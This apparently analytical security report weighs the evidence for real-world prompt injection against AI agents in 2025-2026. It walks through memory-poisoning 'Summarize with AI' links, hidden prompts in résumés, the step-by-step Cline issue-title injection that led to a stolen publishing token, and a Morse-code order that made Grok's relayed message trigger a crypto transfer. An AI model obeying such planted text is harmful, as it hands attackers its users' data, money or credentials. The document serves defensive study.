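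A website could also evade an archive by showing its payload only to AI agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, checked for this by fetching the same pages as an ordinary browser and as a declared AI agent. Of 4,705 popular sites, four sent agents text addressed to AI systems but did not send it to browsers. Two of these served documentation for coding agents, one served an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, a news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored copy. Of 77 sites with wording typical of injections or attempts to sway AI answers, 76 showed the same text to browsers.

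So ordinary archives probably miss little content of this kind on popular sites. But less popular sites matter more, because Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions were concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. A site could also recognize a genuine agent by its network address, which Chen and colleagues could not imitate. They requested 326 URLs through Anthropic's real fetching service, but mainly to learn which sites would allow it access.

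For companies, the largest gap is private material. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, and it has no access to a company's mail, shared files or support tickets. An attacker targeting one company has good reason to prefer those channels, because an email goes directly to the right mailbox and leaves nothing in public, while a web page works only if the company's agent happens to visit it. A low rate of data-theft payloads on the web is therefore little reason to assume a low rate in corporate mail.

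### How planted text became "hijacked" agents

Some of the exaggeration started with the companies that found the payloads. Unit 42 wrote in its summary that web-based injection "is being actively weaponized", although it reported no confirmed success against an ad checker. Sewani concluded that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the ten cases include no identified agent that acted or person who lost anything.

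News sites then stated the claims more strongly. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* summarized Forcepoint's findings, and SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* summarized the Hackread article. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both Google's and Forcepoint's findings.

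| Original finding | Later account |
|---|---|
| Sewani: coding assistants "could potentially ingest" a command to delete files | Hackread: the attacks "exploit AI assistants like GitHub Copilot" |
| Sewani: a page contains instructions to pay $5,000 | SC Media: hidden commands "allowed" the "illicit delivery of $5,000" |
| Google: attackers "are experimenting" with injection on the web | AI News: pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" |
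| Google: "a relative increase of 32%", with no base | Help Net Security: "a sharp uptick" |

The first three rows describe a written instruction as something an AI system did. SC Media's version would be level 4 if it were true, because it describes a completed theft, but Forcepoint had found only the request for the money.

AI News added an example that is not in Google's post. A recruiter asks an agent to review a candidate's website, and hidden text there makes the agent email out the company's employee directory. The article introduces the example with "Picture", so a careful reader can tell it is hypothetical. But it is the only attack on a company that the article describes, and it appears under a headline that attributes a warning about real hijackings to Google's researchers.

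Some of the coverage differed. SecurityWeek mentioned both the increase and the low sophistication in its headline, and Help Net Security reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

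## Manipulated recommendations and résumés

Two studies from 2026 searched private material that web archives leave out, and both found text meant to sway AI systems. Microsoft found it in email links written by ordinary businesses. Researchers in the other study found it in résumés that the recruiting-software company hireEZ gave them from its own systems. Job applicants, or people helping them, had altered those résumés.

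### Links that plant a memory

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. An accountant might have Copilot remember that she wants figures in euros. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to add entries of their own, a practice it named AI recommendation poisoning. It works like this:

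1. A company puts the button on an article. The button links to an AI assistant's website, and the end of the web address contains a prompt.
2. A reader clicks, and the assistant opens in the reader's own account with the prompt already in the input box.
3. The assistant starts to answer. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a web-security company's account of similar buttons on commercial sites, says this happens without any confirmation.
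4. The prompt asks for a summary, which the reader expects. It also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
5. If the memory feature accepts this, it saves the line alongside the reader's real preferences.
6. Weeks later the reader asks for a recommendation, and the saved line may tilt the answer.

Microsoft demonstrated the first five steps with an invented productivity website, which ended up in an assistant's list of saved memories. It illustrated the last step with an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation. Microsoft followed this example with the statement "This isn't a thought experiment." It had observed companies trying to plant memories, but it reported no skewed answers or resulting purchases.

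Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in its summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store a whole advertisement in the assistant's memory. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so the figure doesn't show how many people received them. It gave customers a way to find employees who had clicked, but published no click figures of its own.

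The links reached real mailboxes, which is level 2. Level 3 would require a real user's memory list containing the planted line. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, goes further and treats the harm as realized because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. It also gives a figure of "over 50 companies", apparently confusing prompts with companies. The entry's text is labeled "AI generated".

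Microsoft gives no success rates, saying only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. In multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behavior, which it credits to protections it keeps updating. These include filters for known injection patterns, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, and a page where users can inspect and delete memories. The separation looks like the weakest of these against a pre-filled link, because the link's text arrives as the user's own request.

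A planted memory may have little effect even after an assistant saves it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a laboratory benchmark of poisoned agent memories, found that planted entries had less effect on every system tested when the memory also held a long, harmless conversation history, because each stored item was then less likely to be retrieved. The benchmark covered systems such as Letta and Mem0, so the result may not apply to Copilot or ChatGPT. If it does, a heavy user would be harder to influence this way than a new user.

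### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés. hireEZ sampled 83,277 of them from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, the databases in which employers keep job applications, and went back to July 2019. Jiang works at hireEZ, which has built the study's detectors into its product and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

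The main detector first looks for text that software can extract from a PDF but a person would hardly see, such as type smaller than about 4 points or letters nearly the color of the page. A language model then classifies each suspicious excerpt as deliberate manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. A second, slower detector gives a model images of the pages along with the extracted text and prompts it to identify any extracted text missing from the images.

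Both detectors processed 62,029 of the résumés from the matching product, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

On these figures, 86.1% of the main detector's flags were correct, against 92.7% for the second. The researchers used the main detector for the full collection because it cost about $20 instead of $2,680. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

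Zhang and colleagues call their figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, which is too confident. If 14% of the flags are wrong, the share drops to about 0.9%. Missed cases would raise it, but a hand check of 100 unflagged résumés is too small to show by how much. Even if 2% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 13% of the time. The figure is a reasonable estimate, but the true share could be higher or lower.

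According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup reported hidden text in roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Max Leaming, who heads ManpowerGroup's data work, said in an interview for *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that the 10% applied only to résumés scanned by one new system and that the share of all résumés was probably in single digits.

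The trend is less alarming than the study's abstract suggests with its claim that prevalence "has increased noticeably over the past one to two years". In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. The researchers suspect that applicants became more careful as employers learned to look for manipulation, though they have no data to test this. They also estimate that the number of manipulated résumés in the matching product kept growing, because applications grew faster than the share fell. This growth in applications fits the wider market, where Fortune (2025) reported that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year.

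### Mostly keywords

In 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, the hidden text consisted of material such as lists of skills, descriptions of experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions to an AI system. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection and count it as prompt injection. But applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, to get past software that only searched for words.

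If prompt injection means text that an AI system treats as an instruction, only the remaining 9.5% and 4.3% qualify, or about 140 résumés (one in 1,400). Nordqvist (2026) did not make this distinction in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* and reported that 1% contained hidden instructions, overstating the finding by a factor of about 14.

One in 1,400 is still about 70 times the rate per web address in the Common Crawl study. The difference makes sense, since applicants have good reason to expect a machine to read the file and know exactly what result they want.

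The instructions were unsophisticated. About 60% combined several well-known tricks, and about 28% simply asked for the applicant to be hired or recommended. None used the computer-generated strings of apparent gibberish that researchers use to steer a particular model. General-purpose injection detectors still did badly, because most of the hidden text looks like ordinary résumé content. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, one of these detectors caught seven and another caught five. A third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the clean résumés.

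### Whether it gets anyone a job

Zhang and colleagues had no records of who got an interview and chose not to test the hidden text on live hiring systems, so their study also reaches only level 2. It is unclear whether a language model ever read the older résumés.

The evidence that hidden prompts help job applicants is anecdotal. A recent graduate told The New York Times that about 60 applications with a normal résumé produced one interview, while about 30 with hidden prompts produced six, and then a job. Fame Razak, a London consultant, received five invitations within days of adding a prompt, though at least one recruiter rejected him after finding it. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the graduate's, but she sent the two batches at different times, nobody knows which employers used a language model, and people for whom the trick failed have less reason to contact a reporter.

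Recruiters doubt that the trick works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had been "okay" two years earlier and were now "incredibly slim". Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not name a legitimate tracking system that the trick would fool, and pointed out that many systems show all the text to the human reviewer. Both have reasons to discourage the trick, and Leaming was also defending his own company's detection system.

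Laboratory results show that an instruction in a résumé could plausibly improve its ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally experienced and one résumé contained an instruction to prefer its owner, that applicant rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. In a group with mixed experience, DeepSeek moved a less experienced applicant up by 6.5 places. The advantage shrank as more applicants included such an instruction, and with DeepSeek it nearly vanished once about 80% did. At a rate of one résumé in 1,400, a real applicant who did this would usually be the only one. However, real screening has more steps. Software may reduce the résumé to a few fields before a model ranks it, which would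 discard the instruction, and employers may use better models than these two.

In *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), hidden instructions had a much higher success rate, manipulating an undefended screener in all 72 cases. Barach programmed the simulated screener to obey any command that reached its instructions, so the 100% rate follows from the test's design. More usefully, Barach observes that an applicant can reword a command to get past a filter, but hiding the command leaves traces in the file whatever the wording, and leaving it visible lets the recruiter see it.

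### Marketing, cheating or attack

The people behind the memory links did not think of themselves as attackers. Metehan Yesilyurt, a search-marketing specialist, published the method under the name CiteMET in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (2025). Three days later, in *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), Yesilyurt thanked hundreds of readers for responding and said teams had started testing it. Microsoft traced the links it found to public tools, including a ready-made CiteMET code package, and wrote, "Every case involved real companies, not hackers or scammers." Marketers have long tried to influence ranking systems, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) traces white-on-white text back to early search optimization. On this view, a firm that asks an assistant to remember it is much like a shop that asks customers to bookmark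 its page. The request is also not completely hidden, since anyone who hovers over the button can read the address.

Unlike a customer who bookmarks a page, someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" to get a summary may also make a lasting change to how the assistant answers without knowing it. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that installs itself without clear consent and keeps showing advertisements, and the comparison seems fair. A button that openly offered to save the company as a preferred source would be marketing, but the links Microsoft describes are attacks in the sense used here because an outsider is trying to control the victim's AI system. The likely damage is a poor purchase, which is less serious than a stolen mailbox.

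Applicants can defend hiding text in their résumés by pointing to recruiters' own use of AI. As Razak put it, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) reports the argument that hidden keywords aren't lies if they relate to the job, and employers' reply that hiding them is deceptive. Natalie Park, a recruiter who finds hidden text almost every week, rejects candidates whose résumés contain it. Leaming won't call the practice malicious, partly because a recruiter or résumé service may have added the text without the applicant's involvement.

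How serious hidden text in a résumé is depends largely on what it says. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has mainly corrects for a crude filter. Invented experience would be fraud even if it were visible. A command to rank one person first is an attack on the screening system that also harms the other applicants.

### Why this may spread before data theft

Manipulating a recommendation is much easier than stealing data because it only requires the assistant to read the marketer's text, whereas theft also requires sensitive data and a way to get it out. The tools are free, and a small success rate is still profitable. Companies also gain little from anonymity, since they have to give their names to be recommended. The victims seldom find out, because a slightly biased answer looks like any other answer. Some manipulation doesn't require hidden text. Evron and Schneier (2025) argue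 in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that staff can steer an AI's meeting notes by speaking in ways that summarizing software favors, though they offer this as a warning, not a count of cases.

The techniques can also be used for worse purposes, such as leaking sensitive data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an August 2026 demonstration in which Varonis made Copilot do this by combining malicious links with planted memories. The flaw has since been patched.

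Neither study can show that marketers and applicants manipulate AI assistants more often than thieves do. Microsoft counted prompts written "for promotional purposes", which partly explains why it found real companies behind every one. A thief's link wouldn't need to praise a brand or ask the assistant to remember anything, so Microsoft's count could miss it.

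## Cline and other agents reported to have obeyed an attacker

The memory links and résumés came with no record of a real system obeying them. The best-documented candidate for such a case involves Cline, an open-source coding tool. Programmers use it inside editors such as Visual Studio Code or as a command-line program downloaded from npm, a public registry of software packages. In February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorized version of Cline, probably after an AI agent followed instructions in a stranger's bug report.

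### From a bug report to the release credentials

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort issues filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing an issue, and it could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) likened this to giving every GitHub user command-line access.

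The agent's own permissions were modest. It could write to issues but could only read the code. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how an attacker could still reach the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The attacker files an issue with instructions in its title, which Cline's software pastes straight into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows them and installs a package from the attacker's copy of the project. The package runs the attacker's code as it installs, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
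3. That code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the older files to make room, and the code puts altered ones in their place.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs inside a job that holds the publishing credentials.

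In November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, GitHub unintentionally made the third step easier when it began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day. Cline's separate job for finished releases did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly credentials could also publish finished releases.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, using his own Anthropic account, and Claude ran the planted command every time. These tests are level 0.

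### Ignored warnings and a surviving token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and tried a last time on 7 February, when he received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

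The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old credentials, that an audit had found no unauthorized releases, and that users did not need to do anything. But Cline had not revoked the npm token. Somebody had deleted the wrong token, and the npm page Cline used to check showed no active tokens.

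At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an outsider used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download packages.

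Cline found no malicious code in the release and no access to user data, and judged the impact low. Its editor extensions, which have millions of installs, were unaffected. Michael Bargury, who investigated the incident with the help of an AI tool, objected to the low rating and argued in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) that the severity was "as high as it gets". Both positions are reasonable, since the attacker sent users an unwanted but legitimate program and could have sent them malware.

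Cline's mistake is also a reason to be cautious about vendors' assurances. Cline told Khan which releases it had checked and for what dates, which is more than Microsoft has disclosed about EchoLeak, but it still got a crucial fact wrong.

### Whether the agent obeyed

Cline's account proves that the flaw existed and that an outsider published the package. The public evidence for the events in between is uneven:

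| Step | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sent instructions to Cline's real agent | An archived copy of a deleted issue | Proved |
| The agent obeyed | No published log | Inferred |
| Altered files reached the nightly job | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February | Probable |
| The attacker took the npm token from that job | No published log | Inferred |
| An outsider used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's account | Proved |

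Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L where "github" has an i, had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The title was an instruction for the agent to install a package from the account's copy of Cline. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

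The attacker's wording closely resembled tests that Khan, a researcher who was trying to get the flaw fixed, had run in a public repository. The attacker probably learned of the flaw from those tests and copied them.

Bargury is highly confident that this account stole the credentials, and dates the theft to the minute the account opened the issue. That time can't be right if the attack worked as Khan describes, because the attacker would have had to wait at least 22 hours for the next nightly job. The account also kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January, so its first attempt may have failed.

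The nightly jobs provide the best evidence that the attack got further. Khan had earlier released Cacheract, a tool that demonstrates this kind of cache tampering. When it malfunctions, a routine cleanup step fails without producing any output, which rarely happens otherwise. Khan found several such failures in Cline's nightly jobs, starting on 31 January. He was still unsure whether the attacker had entered through the issue-sorting agent, though he called that the most obvious path. The anonymous email fits this explanation, since the nightly jobs held both credentials its sender claimed to have.

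Coverage of the incident often leaves out this uncertainty. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, and Cline writes only about what an attacker "could" do. Snyk is probably right, because neither Cline nor Khan describes another way for an outsider to tamper with the cache.

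The log of the agent's run on the 28 January issue would show whether Claude executed the install command. Khan's test logs contain that kind of entry. Cache records could then show whether the same run, or a run on one of the later test issues, planted the files that the nightly job loaded. The nightly job's log might show the token being sent out. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was still reviewing past workflow activity, but its post-mortem gives results only for releases and source code.

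The release is a level 4 case, confirmed by the victim. The public evidence supports only level 2 for the prompt injection, although level 3 is likely.

Bargury believes that the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The package was harmless, and the same account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. The incident was still not a demonstration as this report uses the term, because Cline had not given permission and the package went to strangers.

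### Other attempts on coding agents

Later in February, an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5, tried both prompt injection and conventional attacks on public GitHub projects. Datadog's *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* describes an injection in GitHub issues that targeted the Claude software Cline had used. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's longer account, the software's defenses blocked the attempt. Orca Security lists a second injection, against the ambient-code project on 28 February, as detected and blocked.

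The two injections failed, but Orca lists successful conventional attacks on at least three projects, including the security scanner Trivy, through flaws in their automation scripts. The injections are level 2. Two failures are too few to show how well such agents resist, and Khan's wording had worked every time on the same Claude software.

Microsoft (2026) also saw outsiders place injections in public projects that use AI agents from several vendors. In one case, the agent obeyed an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent added hidden code to a documentation page and proposed the change for publication. The code would have stolen the login sessions of people who visited the page.

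But this happened on a fork, a separate copy of a well-known documentation project. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out which payloads work. If so, the attacker chose a target where success would harm nobody, and the test is closer to level 0 than level 3. The test is still a sign of preparation, because Microsoft could not tell whether the person planned to report the weakness or exploit it.

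### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's AI support assistant acted for outsiders on a much larger scale, though probably not because of prompt injection. Meta launched it in March 2026 to help people with Facebook and Instagram account problems.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker connected through a server near the target's home town, requested a password reset, and asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker choose a new password.

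The hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars. SecurityWeek reports that the cosmetics retailer Sephora was also a victim.

The confirmation is unusually strong because it comes from Meta's own notices to state authorities. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta acknowledged that outsiders had exploited its account recovery system to reset passwords. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. This is level 4.

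Meta's total is a maximum. Meta counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, but it warned that some of those logins may have come from the real owners. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported the total as "at least 20,225 people".

Meta disputes that the AI was at fault. In its letter, the company blames a bug in "a separate code path" that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account, and maintains that the assistant worked as intended. This week in security writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta has an obvious interest in its version, but the video partly supports it. The attacker made a plain request of the kind the assistant was meant to handle, without hidden text or any attempt to override its rules.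 A web form without the email check would have given away the same accounts.

The route is therefore best classed as a conventional flaw in the agent's software. Meta could settle the question by publishing the assistant's standing instructions and some of the conversations. If the assistant had instructions to refuse unfamiliar addresses and attackers' messages got it to accept them anyway, the case would look much more like direct prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom fraudsters also persuade to hand over accounts.

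Reports also disagree about who was safe and when the attacks stopped. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the new email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication, but Meta and the hackers said that a second factor kept them out. Meta said in its letter that it disabled the tool on 31 May. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, two days later more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

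### A payment order in Morse code

In May 2026, an outsider used one public bot to send commands to another. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, runs a trading bot there and creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Anyone who controls the X account can also control its wallet.

The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* concludes that this expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it and pass the translation to Bankr's bot. The translation was a payment order. Because it came from Grok's account, the bot treated it as the wallet owner's instruction and sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB.

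BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the transfer at about $150,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. About 80% of the money has been returned, and the rest is in dispute.

This is the clearest report of a deployed agent obeying injected text, and the service's founder has acknowledged the loss, which is barely enough for level 4. The steps come mostly from press reconstructions, the AI Incident Database qualifies them with "reportedly" and "allegedly", and it is unclear who owned the money. The case is also weak evidence about assistants such as Copilot, because neither bot was searching a company's private files. The attacker also needed no secret way to get the result out, since Bankr's bot existed to carry out payment orders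 posted in public.

| Case | Victim | Route | Confirmation | Harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Cline and users of its command-line program | Stolen token, probably obtained by prompt injection | Cline, for the flaw and the release | Unwanted program; about 4,000 downloads | 4 for the release, 2 for the injection |
| hackerbot-claw, February 2026 | Datadog and ambient-code, as targets | Prompt injection | Datadog for its own case; Orca Security for the other | None from the injections | 2 |
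| Instagram, April–May 2026 | Up to 20,225 account holders | Request to a support agent, with no check of the email address | Meta | Account takeovers | 4 |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Holder of the wallet tied to Grok's account | Prompt injection passed from one bot to another | Bankr's founder | $150,000–200,000, mostly returned | 4, narrowly |
| Copy of a documentation project, reported June 2026 | None | Prompt injection | Microsoft | None | Close to 0 |

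### Tests and runaway agents in the press

Several widely reported incidents from the second half of 2026 involved an AI agent and somebody else's data, but no attack on the victim's own AI. In October, an agent took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which makes software for developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher came forward and explained that the agent had escaped from a test environment. Its operator apparently never meant it to access the company's systems.

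The same distinction excludes a case that Spain's data protection agency was investigating in September. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. Here too, the AI was the attacker's tool. A company needs to secure its logins and software against such break-ins whether or not it uses an AI assistant.

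Grouping these cases with prompt injection can suggest a cause that nobody has found. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, covers agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that left their test environments in July and August. The article names indirect prompt injection as one of the "primary vectors" but identifies no outsider who planted instructions for those agents. Tangermann similarly follows the Instagram takeovers with an incident in which Meta's in-house agent malfunctioned, with no attacker involved, and exposed user data to unauthorized people.

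Research demonstrations cause a different kind of confusion because they use working attacks without real victims. The search-engine title of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, refers to "four July attacks", but the article makes clear that four research teams carried them out. One team showed that a rival browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail.

The claims of exploitation are stronger in two entries in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry on work by Mozilla's 0DIN researchers is titled *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), although its summary describes a demonstration. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) concerns flaws that the security company Capsule Security found in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. According to its AI-generated explanation, the flaws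 "were exploited in practice" and data left the systems. But the entry identifies neither an attacker nor a customer that lost data, and Capsule's own tests would explain the claim.

If that entry were right, it would be an important exception. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of an outsider using prompt injection to steal a company's data from an enterprise assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The searches for the period since June were few and general, and none focused on Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they could have missed one.

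## Salesloft Drift and the theft of an agent's credentials

In August 2025, an attacker copied records from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies without using prompt injection. The attacker used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites so visitors could contact them. Many also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, sales deals and support tickets.

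### How the attacker got the tokens

The break-in began more than four months before the thefts. Salesloft's *Trust Center* page gives the findings of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they added a guest user and set up automated jobs. They used personal access tokens, which take the place of a programmer's password, to search for other secrets, and they downloaded code and secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that Drift used to log in to its customers' systems.

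The public account of the attack is still incomplete. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* listed what Salesloft had not explained, including how the attacker got into GitHub, how they moved from there to AWS, and why the tokens were there to steal. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, answers only some of these questions. It confirms that secrets were stolen, but not that the attacker used one of them to get into the AWS account.

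That is the likely explanation, though. Mandiant's yearly report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), describes the same path as a pattern in the firm's 2025 investigations. Attackers obtained a personal access token, scanned the code for credentials that programmers had left in it, and used those to enter the supplier's cloud systems. In some cases they found customers' tokens there.

### What a stolen token can do

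Drift's tokens followed a standard called OAuth, under which a user approves one program's access to another, as IT Brew (2025) explains. In a typical setup, it works like this:

1. An administrator at the customer signs in to Salesforce, usually with a password and a second factor such as a code from a phone, and approves Drift's access.
2. Salesforce issues Drift an access token, which expires, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token.
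3. Drift attaches the access token to each request, for example to save a website visitor's contact details. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that it permits the request.
4. A thief who has copied the token attaches it to a request of their own. Salesforce makes the same check and returns the data.

The password and the second factor protect only the first step. An attacker with a stolen token enters at the fourth step, where Salesforce no longer requires either. Mandiant compares such tokens to reusable keys.

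Changing the administrator's password may not stop an attacker who has stolen an app's token, so someone has to revoke the token itself. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), an alert to companies, warned that a malicious app with an approved token gets past second factors, password resets and login monitoring, and that its activity can look like that of a trusted integration. The warning concerned a different group, which tricked staff into approving the app, but a token stolen from a genuine app gives an attacker the same advantages.

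A customer can make a stolen token less useful by limiting the network addresses it works from. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. The thief used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If a customer's Salesforce had accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses, it would have rejected the thief's requests.

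The thief did not need to deceive Drift's language model, because the token worked directly on the database. Defenses against prompt injection were therefore irrelevant, including one that Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* on 14 August, during the thefts. Salesforce said its own AI agents would ask a person to confirm before they updated a customer's contact details.

### Ten days of queries

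The thefts ran from about 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant. The thief, whom Google labels UNC6395, counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support tickets, then exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google concluded that the main purpose was to collect such credentials.

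Support tickets are a good place to look, because customers who need help sometimes paste in logs or keys. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account of how the thief went about it:

| Time (UTC) | What the thief did in Cloudflare's Salesforce system |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with Drift's credential and listed the kinds of records |
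| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support tickets and ran a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle tickets, and checked the limits on requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the tickets |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Switched to a new network address and exported the text of the tickets in just over three minutes |
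| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The thief got the tickets' subject lines, text and contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious use of them.

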